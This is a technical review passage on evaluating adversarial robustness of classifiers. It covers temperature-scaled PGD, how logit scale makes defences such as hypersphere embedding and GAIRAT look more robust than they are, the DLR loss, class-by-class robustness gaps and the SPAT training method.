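
The table gives robust accuracy under PGD first and under Temperature-PGD second. "Madry" is standard adversarial training, and HE is hypersphere embedding, a defence that limits the size of the logits. Tian and colleagues reported HE at two temperatures. CV is the variance of robust accuracy across classes, and MCD is the gap between the best and worst classes.

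| | Madry, T = 0.5 | TRADES, T = 0.2 | MART, T = 0.2 | HE, T = 0.2 | HE, T = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 52.1 → 51.8 | 56.3 → 54.6 | 58.2 → 54.3 | 60.7 → 57.3 | 60.7 → 50.4 |
| Cat | 25.3 → 25.2 | 29.4 → 26.2 | 35.4 → 26.3 | 34.5 → 29.4 | 34.5 → 17.6 |
| Deer | 36.7 → 33.9 | 40.6 → 35.6 | 37.7 → 27.5 | 47.9 → 43.1 | 47.9 → 23.0 |
| Bird | 39.1 → 38.8 | 37.8 → 36.7 | 45.1 → 41.5 | 41.0 → 38.4 | 41.0 → 33.3 |
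| Dog | 38.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 43.0 | 43.5 → 41.5 | 51.5 → 47.8 | 51.5 → 41.6 |
| Average of six easy classes | 63.7 → 63.6 | 68.7 → 67.4 | 70.2 → 67.8 | 72.1 → 69.1 | 72.1 → 64.8 |
| CV | 224.3 → 235.6 | 263.6 → 291.6 | 235.1 → 311.3 | 224.8 → 240.8 | 224.8 → 363.5 |
| MCD | 46.3 → 46.8 | 51.1 → 53.8 | 42.6 → 50.8 | 44.8 → 45.4 | 44.8 → 54.1 |

At T = 0.02, average robust accuracy falls by 0.3 points for Madry, 1.7 for TRADES, 3.9 for MART and 10.3 for HE. The measured gap between classes widens in every column. The normalised standard deviation, which allows for the lower average, also rises in every column, for example from 0.26 to 0.32 for MART and from 0.25 to 0.38 for HE. A test at T = 1 can therefore understate how uneven a network's robustness is across classes.

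PGD can also rank defences wrongly. MART's accuracy on cats, the worst class, is 10.1 points higher than that of standard adversarial training under PGD, but only 1.1 points higher under Temperature-PGD. Switching from PGD to Temperature-PGD also moves HE from the highest average accuracy of the four defences to the lowest, and from second-best on cats to worst.

Temperature-PGD barely changes the results for Madry's network. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the network's steeper confidences, which already give PGD a clear direction. Accuracy on deer falls by 2.8 points, but no other class falls by more than 0.8, and cars, horses and trucks do slightly better than under PGD. Differences that small could come from the random starts. The drop for TRADES may also vary between training runs. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that TRADES overstates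 robustness only some of the time, and links the overstatement to gradient masking.

The extra errors only partly follow the division into hard and easy classes. Frog is an easy class, but under TRADES, MART and HE at T = 0.02 it loses more accuracy than bird or dog. This fits Tian and colleagues' finding that animals have flatter confidences than vehicles, except that horse loses very little.

The pattern could also have a cause other than flat confidence. Hard classes have more images that barely survive PGD, so almost any stronger attack would find most of its new errors there. The step from FGSM to PGD had the same effect with T fixed at 1. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to compare how much accuracy each class loses under Temperature-PGD and under another attack that lowers average accuracy by the same amount.

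Tian and colleagues ran a margin attack, a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, on 2,000 test images. It was weaker than plain PGD on all four defences, and HE kept 63.6% accuracy against it. This seems odd, because an attack at very low temperature is nearly a margin attack, so the two should perform about equally well. They probably differ because the Carlini–Wagner version uses a different search procedure as well as a different loss.

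Untargeted cross-entropy attacks at T = 1 still miss errors in recent networks. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) tested a CIFAR-10 network with AutoAttack's version of PGD. Robust accuracy was 70.28% under the untargeted cross-entropy attack and 67.29% under targeted attacks, which took seven times as long. On a CIFAR-100 network, the figures were 44.06% and 38.81%.

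Much of that gap closed when Al-Najjar and Jelasity used cross-entropy only to initialise the attack and then switched to AutoAttack's ratio of logit differences. This lowered accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network to 67.67%, while the reverse order lowered it only to 69.55%. A temperature that starts at 1 and then falls might work similarly, but they didn't test one. They also report only averages, so their results don't show whether the missed errors are mainly in hard classes.

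Temperature has no effect on the ratio loss, so this problem should affect papers that report class-by-class accuracy under AutoAttack, as Medi and colleagues do, much less than papers whose strongest attack is PGD-20. Other attacks also rescale the logits. For example, *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) uses one that multiplies them by 10.

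### Why hypersphere embedding loses most

*Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) introduced HE. HE scales the class vectors W_j and the image's internal description h to length 1, and drops the constant that an ordinary network adds to each logit. Each logit is then the cosine of the angle between W_j and h, so it lies between −1 and 1.

Logits in such a narrow range give very flat probabilities at T = 1. With ten classes, no class can get a probability above 45%. If the class vectors point as far away from each other as possible, even an image that matches its class perfectly gives that class a probability of only 25%.

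The weights in the attack are just as flat. Suppose the cosine for dog is 0.2 higher than for truck when the model sees a cat picture. Dog then gets 1.2 times the weight of truck at T = 1, 2.7 times at T = 0.2 and about 22,000 times at T = 0.02. T = 1 is therefore already a high temperature for HE, and the standard attack pushes the picture almost equally towards all nine wrong classes. Lowering T makes the attack push mainly towards the nearest wrong class again.

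T = 0.02 would probably fail on an ordinary network. If the true class leads by 2 logits, dividing by T raises the lead to 100, and 32-bit gradients vanish at about 88. This may partly explain why the best temperature was 0.5 for Madry and 0.02 for HE. The search went no lower than 0.02, so HE could be even less robust than the attack showed.

Pang and colleagues had already seen part of this effect in average accuracy. Their training loss multiplies the cosines by 15, which is equivalent to T = 0.067, and subtracts a margin of 0.2 from the cosine of the true class. The attacks they used in training and in their main tests have neither the multiplier nor the margin. When they attacked the trained network with the full training loss, accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 59.36% to 55.25%, and HE's lead over standard adversarial training shrank from 5.4 points to 1.3. A separately trained HE network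 scored 53.16% under AutoAttack.

Their theory has a related weakness. To show that HE makes attacks more efficient, they assume that one wrong class has a much higher probability than all the others. That is reasonable for ordinary logits, but two cosines can differ by at most 2, so at T = 1 no class can have more than 7.4 times the probability of another. In practice the ratio is usually much smaller.

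Pang and colleagues also expected HE to reduce class imbalance. They argued that if the class vectors had equal lengths, the attack's preference for similar classes would affect training less. Tian and colleagues' results don't support this. Under PGD, HE's variance across classes is about the same as that of standard adversarial training, and under Temperature-PGD it is the highest of the four.

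### A smaller TRADES weight for dogs

Tian and colleagues tried to make training fairer by changing the TRADES weight β rather than a temperature. They gave each class c its own weight β_c instead of using one value for all classes. They kept β_c at the usual 6 for nine classes and varied it only for dogs, the class most often confused with cats. When they lowered the dog weight from 6 to 0.5, robust accuracy rose from 26.2% to 33.6% on cats and fell from 43.0% to 34.1% on dogs. They measured both under Temperature-PGD, so weak test attacks are a less likely explanation for the gain on cats.

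A smaller weight on dogs puts less pressure on the network to give consistent predictions around dog images only. Presumably the boundary between the two classes then moves towards the dogs and leaves more room for the cats. The search for the perturbed image doesn't use this weight, so for a given network the attack direction stays the same and only the update to the network's parameters changes.

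The experiment shifts robustness from one class to the other with a small net loss, since cats gain 7.4 points and dogs lose 8.9. If robust accuracy on the other eight classes doesn't change, worst-class robust accuracy still rises by the full 7.4 points. Tian and colleagues tried this on only one pair of classes, but they suggest that other similar pairs could be balanced the same way.

They also replaced the backgrounds of all 1,000 cat test photos with plain white, after noticing that the most robust cat photos had white backgrounds. This raised robust accuracy on cats from 26.2% to 40.3%, or to 43.5% when combined with the lower dog weight. The method can't be used as a defence in this form, because someone has to know which photos show cats before changing them. Plain backgrounds may help every class, or they may just make the network more likely to predict "cat".

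### A temperature in the training attack

The obvious next experiment is to use one temperature in the training attack, keep the weight update at T = 1 and train on classes of equal size. Nobody seems to have published class-by-class results for it. In their survey of related work, Shah and colleagues cite Tian and colleagues and describe eight training methods that aim to make robustness more even. The approaches include reweighting classes, varying the attack strength by class, penalising patterns in the confusion matrix and selecting harder examples, but Shah and colleagues don't mention a temperature in the attack for any of the eight methods.

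Most experiments that use a temperature in adversarial training don't test whether it helps the attack find more errors in hard classes. Xuan and colleagues changed the temperature in the training loss but generated their attacks at T = 1. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) combined adversarial training with a training temperature of 20 on text classifiers that recognise emotions. With PGD training, accuracy rose from 28.83% to 30.58% under one word-substitution attack and by less than one percentage point under three others. These results are averaged over classes and don't isolate the effect of the attack used in training.

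The closest class-by-class evidence comes from Al-Najjar, Megyeri and Jelasity (2024), in *Adversarial Training without Hard Labels*. Their training attack looks for the perturbation that changes the logits most, measured by squared error. This is close to a TRADES attack at very high temperature. If d_k is the change in logit k and d̄ is the average change, then for large T

KL ≈ (1 / (2·C·T²)) · Σ_k (d_k − d̄)²

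The factor in front doesn't affect the direction, so the high-temperature attack maximises the squared changes in the logits after subtracting the average change. The squared-error attack leaves out the subtraction, so moving all logits up or down together can also increase its objective, even though this doesn't help to fool the network. Neither attack gives more weight to the classes with the highest probabilities, so raising the truck logit from −5 to −3 counts as much as raising the dog logit from 1.5 to 3.5.

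Al-Najjar and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks, tested them with AutoAttack, and averaged the accuracies over three runs. They computed the standard deviation across the classes' robust accuracies.

| Method, CIFAR-10 | Average robust accuracy | Standard deviation across classes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 47.17 | 17.8 |
| TRADES | 50.26 | 17.0 |
| HAT | 49.68 | 16.5 |
| Squared error on logits | 50.56 | 16.0 |

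The squared-error method has the smallest spread and the highest average, so its smaller spread did not come from doing worse on easy classes overall. But the spread is only one point smaller than with TRADES, and the paper doesn't report worst-class accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the standard deviation was 17.9, compared with 18.3 for TRADES.

The improvement is also hard to attribute to the attack, because the method replaces hard labels with the outputs of an ordinarily trained teacher network and uses squared error in the weight update too. HAT also learns from an ordinary teacher but keeps the hard labels, and it gets half of the improvement over TRADES. Al-Najjar and colleagues tried a version of their method with KL divergence in place of squared error, which would have been a better comparison, but they reported only its averages. Squared error did better at every setting on CIFAR-10, while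 the KL version had the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-100.

HE is a second indirect case. Pang and colleagues trained it with an attack that pushes almost equally toward every wrong class, but used a much lower temperature for the weight update. Under the strongest attack that Tian and colleagues found for each defence, HE classified only 17.6% of cats correctly, against 25.2% for standard adversarial training. This is some evidence against softened training attacks, but HE also changes the last layer and adds a margin, either of which could be responsible.

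The argument for sharpening the training attack is that PGD at T = 1 misses errors that Temperature-PGD later finds, mostly in cats, deer and other hard classes. A network trained only on what PGD finds gets no training on those perturbations. Training at T = 1 may even reward the network for flat confidences, which weaken the attack and so lower the training loss without any real gain in robustness. A sharper attack would remove some of that reward. For standard adversarial training, however, a sharper attack finds few additional errors, since lowering T reduced the robust accuracy of Madry's network by only 0.3 points.

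A sharper attack also pushes cat and dog images more directly towards each other's class. Tian and colleagues' experiment with the dog weight suggests that these two classes compete, so attacking both harder might not help the weaker one. There is also evidence that stronger training attacks hurt hard classes. Early in training, some of the attack could be wasted, because a low temperature would focus it on the highest wrong logit, which may then be close to arbitrary.

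*Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) offers an argument for softening. It defines "target-class fairness" as how close the predicted classes of the adversarial examples come to an even distribution, and conjectures that this evenness is closely tied to balanced robustness across classes. Raising T is a simple way to move the predictions towards an even distribution. It would also weaken the attack on cat images, because less of each perturbation would push towards the dog class.

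But even an attack that isn't aimed at a particular wrong class makes the network misclassify many cats as dogs, and real attackers have no reason to spread their effort. A network trained mainly on diffuse perturbations may be poorly prepared for a direct push across the nearest boundary, which would hurt hard classes most because their images lie closest to a boundary. On balance, the case for softening looks weaker than the case for mild sharpening, but this judgement is based on the mechanism and two confounded experiments.

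A direct test would train otherwise identical networks with attack temperatures from perhaps 0.2 to 5, repeat each run several times because worst-class accuracy is noisy, and measure every class under AutoAttack. It should also record the size of the logits during training, since the attack depends only on z / T.

The arguments above lead to different predictions for cats. If the main problem is errors that PGD misses in training, a sharper attack should improve robustness on cats in MART but do very little in standard adversarial training. If the main problem is competition with dogs, a sharper attack should not improve robustness on cats with either method, and may well reduce it.

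## How logit scale can make a model look more robust than it is

Multiplying all of a network's logits by 10 changes none of its predictions, so it doesn't change how robust the network is. But it can greatly change the robustness measured by a PGD attack on cross-entropy, because the attack depends on the size of the logits. In *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) multiplied the logits of a TRADES network by factors from 0.001 to 1,000, and its accuracy under PGD varied widely.

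Using a temperature in the training loss tends to cause this rescaling. Training at T = 10 fits z / 10 to the labels, so the network can reach the same loss as one trained at T = 1 by learning logits ten times as large. In practice the factor is only roughly ten, because the starting weights, learning rate and weight decay also affect how large the logits grow.

The usual test then attacks the finished network at T = 1. If the logits have grown tenfold, this is like attacking an ordinary network at T = 0.1. If training at T = 0.1 has shrunk them tenfold, it is like attacking at T = 10. An apparent gain from temperature could therefore come entirely from a badly scaled attack, including any gain in the ResNet-50 that Xuan and colleagues trained at high temperatures. Ruling this out requires attacks whose strength doesn't depend on logit scale.

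### Logits that are too large

Croce and Hein showed in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* that logit scale made PGD overestimate the robustness of a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and others published in 2019. They ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, which is equivalent to attacking at those temperatures. At T = 1, the gradient was exactly zero for almost every colour value, and PGD had almost no effect. Dividing the logits restored the gradient and gave a much lower and much more accurate estimate of robustness.

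On the full test set, Croce and Hein found that the network classified 81.30% of clean images correctly and 79.67% under AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack, but only 40.22% under all four attacks together. They also tried six versions of PGD on cross-entropy, with three step sizes and with or without momentum. All six left accuracy at exactly 78.94%, as one would expect if the images never moved from their random starting points. With a margin loss, the same six versions cut accuracy to between 40% and 43%.

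The cause is rounding, which reduces the whole gradient to zero once the true class's logit, after division by T, leads the others by more than about 88. With a lead of 500, PGD therefore has no gradient to follow at T = 1. At T = 10 the lead shrinks to 50, and the gradient for the wrong classes' logits is still nonzero. At T = 100 the lead shrinks to 5, and rounding no longer removes any of the gradient.

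### Logits that are too small

GAIRAT (geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training) fails in the opposite direction. It counts the PGD steps needed to fool the network on each training image and gives images that need few steps more weight in the loss. The network is usually easier to fool on images from hard classes, so GAIRAT shifts training towards those classes, much as a low temperature in the training loss does.

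In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues multiplied the logits by 10, equivalent to T = 0.1, and attacked models trained with this method. They used PGD-20 and PGD+, a stronger version with 40 steps and five random starts. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Friendly adversarial training is a milder variant of adversarial training that uses images that only just fool the network.

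| Training method | PGD-20, T = 1 | PGD-20, T = 0.1 | PGD+, T = 1 | PGD+, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.73 | 52.61 | 46.08 | 49.96 |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79 | 68.63 | 45.80 | 69.30 |
| GAIRAT | 53.76 | 43.89 | 50.32 | 43.27 |

At T = 1, GAIRAT leads standard adversarial training by 7.0 points under PGD-20. When each network is instead tested at whichever of the two temperatures hurts it most, GAIRAT trails by 2.8 points. The T = 1 figures come from the original papers and the others from new tests, so small differences between columns mean little. Hitaj and colleagues also tried logit multipliers from 0.01 to 100, and GAIRAT was weakest at 10 while the other two networks were weakest at 1. Testing only at T = 0.1 would therefore have been as misleading for those two as testing only at T = 1 was for GAIRAT.

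They explain the result by arguing that larger logits restore the gradient, and cite Croce and Hein's experiment as support, but Croce and Hein restored the gradient by making the logits smaller. The direction of the attack is the more likely explanation. If GAIRAT's logits are close together, PGD at T = 1 pushes each image towards many wrong classes at once, while T = 0.1 pushes it mainly towards the nearest one. This would also explain why 200 steps of PGD barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, since extra steps in the same diffuse direction don't help much.

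Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, found the kind of small logit gaps that this explanation depends on. They measured how far the true class's logit exceeded the highest wrong-class logit on attacked training images. Under standard adversarial training, the gaps formed two groups, one large and one near zero. Under GAIRAT, only the group near zero appeared. GAIRAT had reduced the gaps for easy images without widening those for difficult ones.

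The size of a lead matters only relative to how fast the logits change as the image changes, because dividing all logits by 10 would shrink every lead without changing a prediction. Kanai and colleagues also estimated this, by counting images whose lead was smaller than the largest change estimated from the gradients within the perturbation limit. Rescaling the logits multiplies both quantities by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the count. GAIRAT still did worse than standard adversarial training. It was also less accurate under AutoAttack, at 41.8% versus 51.9% on a large network and 37.7% versus 48.0% on ResNet-18.

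Hypersphere embedding, on which Temperature-PGD found ten points more errors than PGD, shows the same pattern. Xu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 using TRADES with and without hypersphere embedding. Adding it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 from 55.23% to 61.45%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell slightly, from 50.06% to 49.86%.

*Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) surveys 19 published CIFAR-10 defences and finds both failures. Four of the defences had unusual logits or gradients, and PGD overstated the accuracy of each by more than 7 points compared with stronger attacks. Two of the four never gave any class a probability above 0.51. To correct for scale, Schwinn and colleagues divided each image's logits by their largest absolute value and multiplied by a constant, which in effect gives every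 image its own temperature. This alone cut the measured accuracy of a defence with very small logits from 52.34% to 18.29%.

The two failures probably distort the balance between classes in different ways. When logits are moderately too large, the gradient vanishes first for images with the largest leads, which come mostly from easy classes, so a test at T = 1 would overstate the robustness of those classes and exaggerate the gap between easy and hard classes. When logits are too small, the attack concentrates less on the nearest wrong class, which probably hides more errors in hard classes, as it did for cats and deer under hypersphere embedding.

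The gap in robustness between classes remains under an attack that ignores logit scale, so it is not an artefact of scale. Schwinn and colleagues averaged confusion tables over their models under such an attack and found that about 27% of cats, 34% of deer, 40% of birds and 45% of dogs were classified correctly, against 59% to 77% in the other six classes.

### Recalibrating text classifiers

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues deliberately changed the logit scale. They applied an extreme temperature (T), after training, to a DeBERTa language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The predictions stayed the same, but a low T raised the probability of the predicted class to almost 100%, and a high T left both classes at almost exactly 50%.

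The attacks here replace words or letters one at a time and keep the changes that most reduce the model's confidence in the right answer. They fail because, if that confidence barely moves, there is no way to separate useful changes from useless ones. Temperature can't change which wrong class an attack favours, since with two classes there is only one.

An attacker can undo this by choosing a new temperature. In recalibration, the simpler of two methods, the attacker picks the temperature T at which the model's probabilities best fit the labels on held-out clean examples. The attacker searches for adversarial text at that T, then tries the text on the unmodified model. The table shows accuracy under the attacks PWWS, which swaps words for synonyms, and DeepWordBug, which alters characters.

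| Model | PWWS | PWWS, recalibrated | DeepWordBug | DeepWordBug, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.42 | – | 20.11 | – |
| Made overconfident after training | 59.29 | 20.45 | 65.60 | 21.64 |
| Made underconfident after training | 25.17 | 27.58 | 32.18 | 31.52 |
| Trained with gradient normalisation | 53.03 | 21.36 | 59.10 | 21.11 |
| PGD training with gradient normalisation | 64.45 | 25.20 | 67.02 | 25.74 |

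Recalibration removed nearly all of the overconfident models' false robustness. A developer can cause the problem by accident, as happened with the fourth and fifth models. Gradient normalisation, which rescales the gradient during training, made these two models about 99.9% confident in their answers.

Recalibration did not work on the underconfident model, so Raina and colleagues needed their second method, which searches for the T that gives the lowest accuracy under attack. It lowered accuracy to 20.86% and 21.98%, close to the ordinary model's. A better-calibrated temperature therefore does not always give a stronger attack, which is a reason to try a range of temperatures.

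Raising the temperature during training, by contrast, improved accuracy under attack even after recalibration. Raina and colleagues trained a model at T = 200, also with gradient normalisation, and after recalibration its accuracy was 31.49% under PWWS and 35.18% under DeepWordBug, compared with 21.36% and 21.11% for the same training at T = 1. Clean accuracy fell from 88.56% to 87.55%. Adding T = 200 to PGD training raised accuracy under PWWS after recalibration from 25.20% to 31.46%.

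These gains remained after a test that removed most of the false ones, so they are probably real, at least in part. The evidence would be stronger if the comparison had also used the direct search for T, because recalibration failed on the underconfident model. The paper's explanation is that training at a high temperature pushes the logits of different classes further apart, which makes the prediction harder to change. This is less convincing, because recalibration would cancel the effect if all the logits grew together. The training must therefore have changed something besides their scale.

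### A loss without a scale

Croce and Hein designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss to avoid the problem altogether. For an image with true class y it is

DLR = −(z_y − max over i≠y of z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

where z_(1) is the largest logit and z_(3) the third largest. The numerator is the true class's lead over the best wrong class. The minus sign turns a shrinking lead into a rising loss, which is what an attack needs. On its own this is the usual margin loss, and it grows tenfold if the logits do.

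The denominator is the difference between the largest and third-largest logits, so it grows by the same factor as the numerator when the logits are scaled up. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the ratio unchanged, because the numerator and denominator are both differences between logits. For logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.5 for dog and −1.0 for truck, a cat picture has a DLR loss of −0.5 / 3, or about −0.17. Multiplying all three logits by 10 gives −5 / 30, which is the same value. The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the network is right and is positive only when it is wrong.

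The denominator also affects the direction of the attack. Write a for the true class's lead over the runner-up and b for its lead over the third class. While the network is right, the gradient is

∇DLR = (1/b) · [ ∇(z_(2) − z_y) + (a/b) · ∇(z_y − z_(3)) ]

The first term raises the runner-up relative to the true class, as in a margin attack. The second pushes the third class down relative to the true class, whereas cross-entropy pushes every wrong class up somewhat. In the cat picture, a/b is only 1/6, so the second term matters little. But if the second and third classes are tied, a/b is 1 and the true class cancels out, so the attack starts by separating the two wrong classes and does nothing to lower the true one.

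The DLR loss is much more dependable than cross-entropy. On every network that Croce and Hein tested, AutoAttack's DLR attack came within 12 percentage points of the strongest single attack. The cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points behind, on a network that kept 89.48% accuracy under cross-entropy and 0% under DLR.

An attack that is independent of logit scale can still be weak in other ways. On the defence with very small logits, DLR left 21.33% accuracy, while Schwinn and colleagues' full attack, which adds a different loss and random noise in the logits, left 7.54%. On another defence, which used a discontinuous network whose gradients are a poor guide for attacks, DLR left 32.34% and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 20.44%. A longer run of Square Attack on 500 images left 8.0%.

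A network can also adapt to a scale-free attack if it trains against one. Xu and colleagues built an attack that uses only the angles between an image's feature vector and the class vectors, so logit scale can't affect it. They trained networks against this attack with an extra loss term that multiplies the cosines by a constant. When they raised the constant from 10 to 60, lowering T in that term from 0.1 to 0.017, accuracy under their attack rose from 53.34% to 58.47%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 50.05% to 49.06%.

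### Targeted attacks and a cheaper substitute

AutoAttack doesn't use the untargeted DLR loss above. It runs a separate targeted attack towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image. For a target t the loss is

−(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − ½ (z_(3) + z_(4)))

The denominator now includes the fourth logit because the loss would otherwise have zero gradient at some points. With z_(1) − z_(3) as the denominator, the loss would equal −1 wherever the true class ranked first and the target third.

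Targeted attacks help because the class with the second-highest logit is not always the easiest to reach. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted DLR attack was stronger than the untargeted one in 35 of 36 comparisons. The difference was small for well-behaved networks. For example, Mądry and colleagues' network had a robust accuracy of 46.03% under the untargeted attack and 44.28% under the targeted one. For another defence, the difference was 12.5 percentage points. Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only 9 of 99 on CIFAR-100.

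Attacking separate targets takes more compute. Al-Najjar and Jelasity's hybrid attack, which starts with cross-entropy and switches to untargeted DLR, recovers most of the benefit without them. The next table shows their results for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, with 100 steps per attack.

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted cross-entropy | 44.06 | 213 |
| Untargeted DLR | 39.59 | 216 |
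| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 39.00 | 215 |
| The same with extra starting steps | 38.94 | 215 |
| Targeted DLR | 38.81 | 1,241 |

The best hybrid comes within 0.13 points of the targeted attack with about a sixth of the computation. Its extra starting steps push the image away from the class currently ranked tenth, and end once that class stops changing. These steps contribute only 0.06 points here, so most of the improvement over plain DLR comes from starting with cross-entropy. This fits the gradient above, since cross-entropy lowers the true class's logit even when the wrong classes' logits are equal, but Al-Najjar and Jelasity didn't test that explanation.

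The untargeted cross-entropy attack misses more adversarial examples when there are many classes. With the same architecture, robust accuracy under this attack was 3.0 points higher than under the targeted attack on CIFAR-10, 5.3 points higher on CIFAR-100 and 6.2 points higher on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The hybrid attack was within 0.2 points of the targeted attack on all three datasets but 0.7 points behind it on SVHN.

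Even the smallest of these gaps, three points, could mean a much larger drop for one class. On CIFAR-10, three points are about 300 of the 10,000 test images. If half of these missed errors were on cat images, robust accuracy on cats would fall by 15 points, compared with 3 points for every class if the errors were spread evenly.

### A test for balance between classes

Testing whether a training temperature really helps hard classes requires an attack that is strong enough for each class in each network. The following procedure combines the checks above and should also be run on the comparison network.

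1. **Record the logit scale by class.** The typical lead of the true class over the runner-up on clean images is enough. A method that trains cats at a different temperature from cars may give the two classes logits of different sizes, so that no single T suits both.
2. **Sweep T in the attack.** Hitaj and colleagues' range of 0.01 to 100 is wide enough for most networks. At the low end, 64-bit arithmetic or a margin loss avoids the rounding problem.
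3. **Add attacks that ignore scale.** AutoAttack supplies targeted DLR and an attack without gradients. The hybrid attack is a cheaper choice for comparing many settings or training runs, with targeted attacks for the final figures.
4. **Combine the attacks image by image.** An image counts as robust only if it survives every attack at every temperature. Choosing the one T that lowers average accuracy most is not enough, because a different T may be more effective against cats.
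5. **Report every class.** The useful figures are each class's accuracy at T = 1 and under the combined attacks, along with the average and the worst class.

If a gain on cats appears at T = 1 but not under the combined attacks, logit scale is the likely cause. If the gain survives those attacks, it may still be due to chance. At a true accuracy of 25%, the standard error for a single class is about 1.4 points with 1,000 test images per class, and 4.3 points with 100 per class, as in CIFAR-100. Results also vary between training runs, so a gain of two or three points in the worst class needs several runs to be credible.

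Passing the whole procedure doesn't prove that a model is robust. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) notes that AutoAttack has overstated the robustness of several models whose accuracy fell to nearly zero under attacks designed for them. A training method that changes the loss in an unusual way, such as by using a separate temperature for each class, therefore also needs to be tested against an attack designed for that change.

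## SPAT: scaling each logit by class similarity

Self-paced adversarial training (SPAT) gives each logit its own temperature, which depends on how closely the image resembles the logit's class. Hou and colleagues based it on their claim that untargeted attacks in effect target similar classes. They reasoned that if attacks mostly make the model mistake cats for dogs, training should focus most on telling cats from dogs.

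### A temperature for each image and class

SPAT normalises the last layer, much as hypersphere embedding does. It scales every class vector W_j to length 1 and the image's internal description h to a fixed length s, so the logit of class j is s · cos θ_j, where θ_j is the angle between the two vectors. The cosine measures how similar the image is to the class. For a clean image with true class y, the accuracy loss is

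L_acc = −log [ exp(m_y · s · cos θ_y) / Σ_j exp(m_j · s · cos θ_j) ]

with one multiplier for the true class and another for each wrong class:

m_y = 1 − cos θ_y + b

m_j = cos θ_j + b, for j ≠ y

Here b is a small constant, 0.2 by default. (Hou and colleagues call it β, but it is unrelated to the TRADES weight β.) Multiplying a logit by m_j is the same as dividing it by a temperature T_j = 1/m_j. A wrong class that resembles the image therefore gets a lower temperature than one that doesn't, and the true class gets a higher temperature as the image moves closer to that class.

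Each image has its own temperatures, so a cat photo that looks like a truck gets a low temperature for the truck class. The temperatures also change as the network learns, which is why the method is called "self-paced". The formula uses the true label, so the multipliers apply only during training, and at test time the network uses its ordinary logits. Because s is fixed, the network can change only the angles, so it can't cancel the temperatures by scaling up its logits, as it can with a single T in the training loss.

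With b = 0.2, a wrong class has a multiplier above 1 only if its cosine is above 0.8, and the true class has one only if its cosine is below 0.2. Most temperatures are therefore above 1, so SPAT mostly softens the loss.

### A similar and a dissimilar wrong class

Suppose a cat picture has cosines of 0.5 with cat, 0.4 with dog and 0.1 with truck, and s = 5. The last column shows how strongly the loss pushes each cosine, upwards for cat and downwards for the other two. The strength of the push is s times the class's multiplier times its probability for a wrong class, and s times the multiplier times 1 − p_y for the true class. Arrows go from values under the ordinary normalised loss to values under the SPAT loss.

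| Class | Multiplier | T | Logit | Probability | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.7 | 1.43 | 2.50 → 1.75 | 57% → 56% | 2.13 → 1.53 |
| Dog | 0.6 | 1.67 | 2.00 → 1.20 | 35% → 32% | 1.74 → 0.97 |
| Truck | 0.3 | 3.33 | 0.50 → 0.15 | 8% → 11% | 0.39 → 0.17 |

SPAT shifts the emphasis in this image slightly towards dog, the similar class. Dog's push was 4.5 times truck's before scaling and is 5.7 times truck's after. This happens even though truck's probability goes up, which seems contrary to what Hou and colleagues wanted, because the multipliers also scale the gradient and truck has the smallest multiplier.

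The effect is different between images. Suppose an easy car picture has cosines of 0.9 for car, 0.1 for truck and −0.1 for cat. The ordinary loss pushes it towards its own class with a strength of only 0.12, because the network is already 98% confident. SPAT lowers that confidence to 65% and raises the push to 0.53. The cat picture's push towards its own class is 17 times as strong as the car picture's under the ordinary loss, but only 3 times as strong under SPAT.

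SPAT's multipliers sit inside the exponent, where a small multiplier on the true class makes the network less confident, and a less confident image counts for more. SPAT therefore behaves more like training at a high temperature in how it weights images relative to each other. Hou and colleagues describe the multipliers as amplifying the loss from hard pairs and shrinking the loss from easy ones, which would be right for weights placed in front of the loss.

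These figures treat the multipliers as constants when taking the gradient. The published pseudocode, taken literally, also differentiates through them. The scaled true-class logit is then s · cos θ_y · (1.2 − cos θ_y), which peaks at a cosine of 0.6, so the loss would pull the car picture's cosine down from 0.9 towards 0.6.

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness Through Model Optimization on Clean Data* (Yang, 2024) argues for deliberately softening the softmax with a high temperature to keep ordinary training from concentrating on difficult images. SPAT is meant to do the opposite, but most of its temperatures are also high.

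### The attack and the consistency term

The similarity multipliers appear only in the loss on clean images. The training attack maximises a separate robustness loss, which compares the network's probabilities on the clean image, f(x), with those on the perturbed image, f(x′):

L_rob = 0.2 · KL( f(x), f(x′) ) + Σ_j [ f_j(x) · log( f_j(x) / f_j(x′) ) ]²

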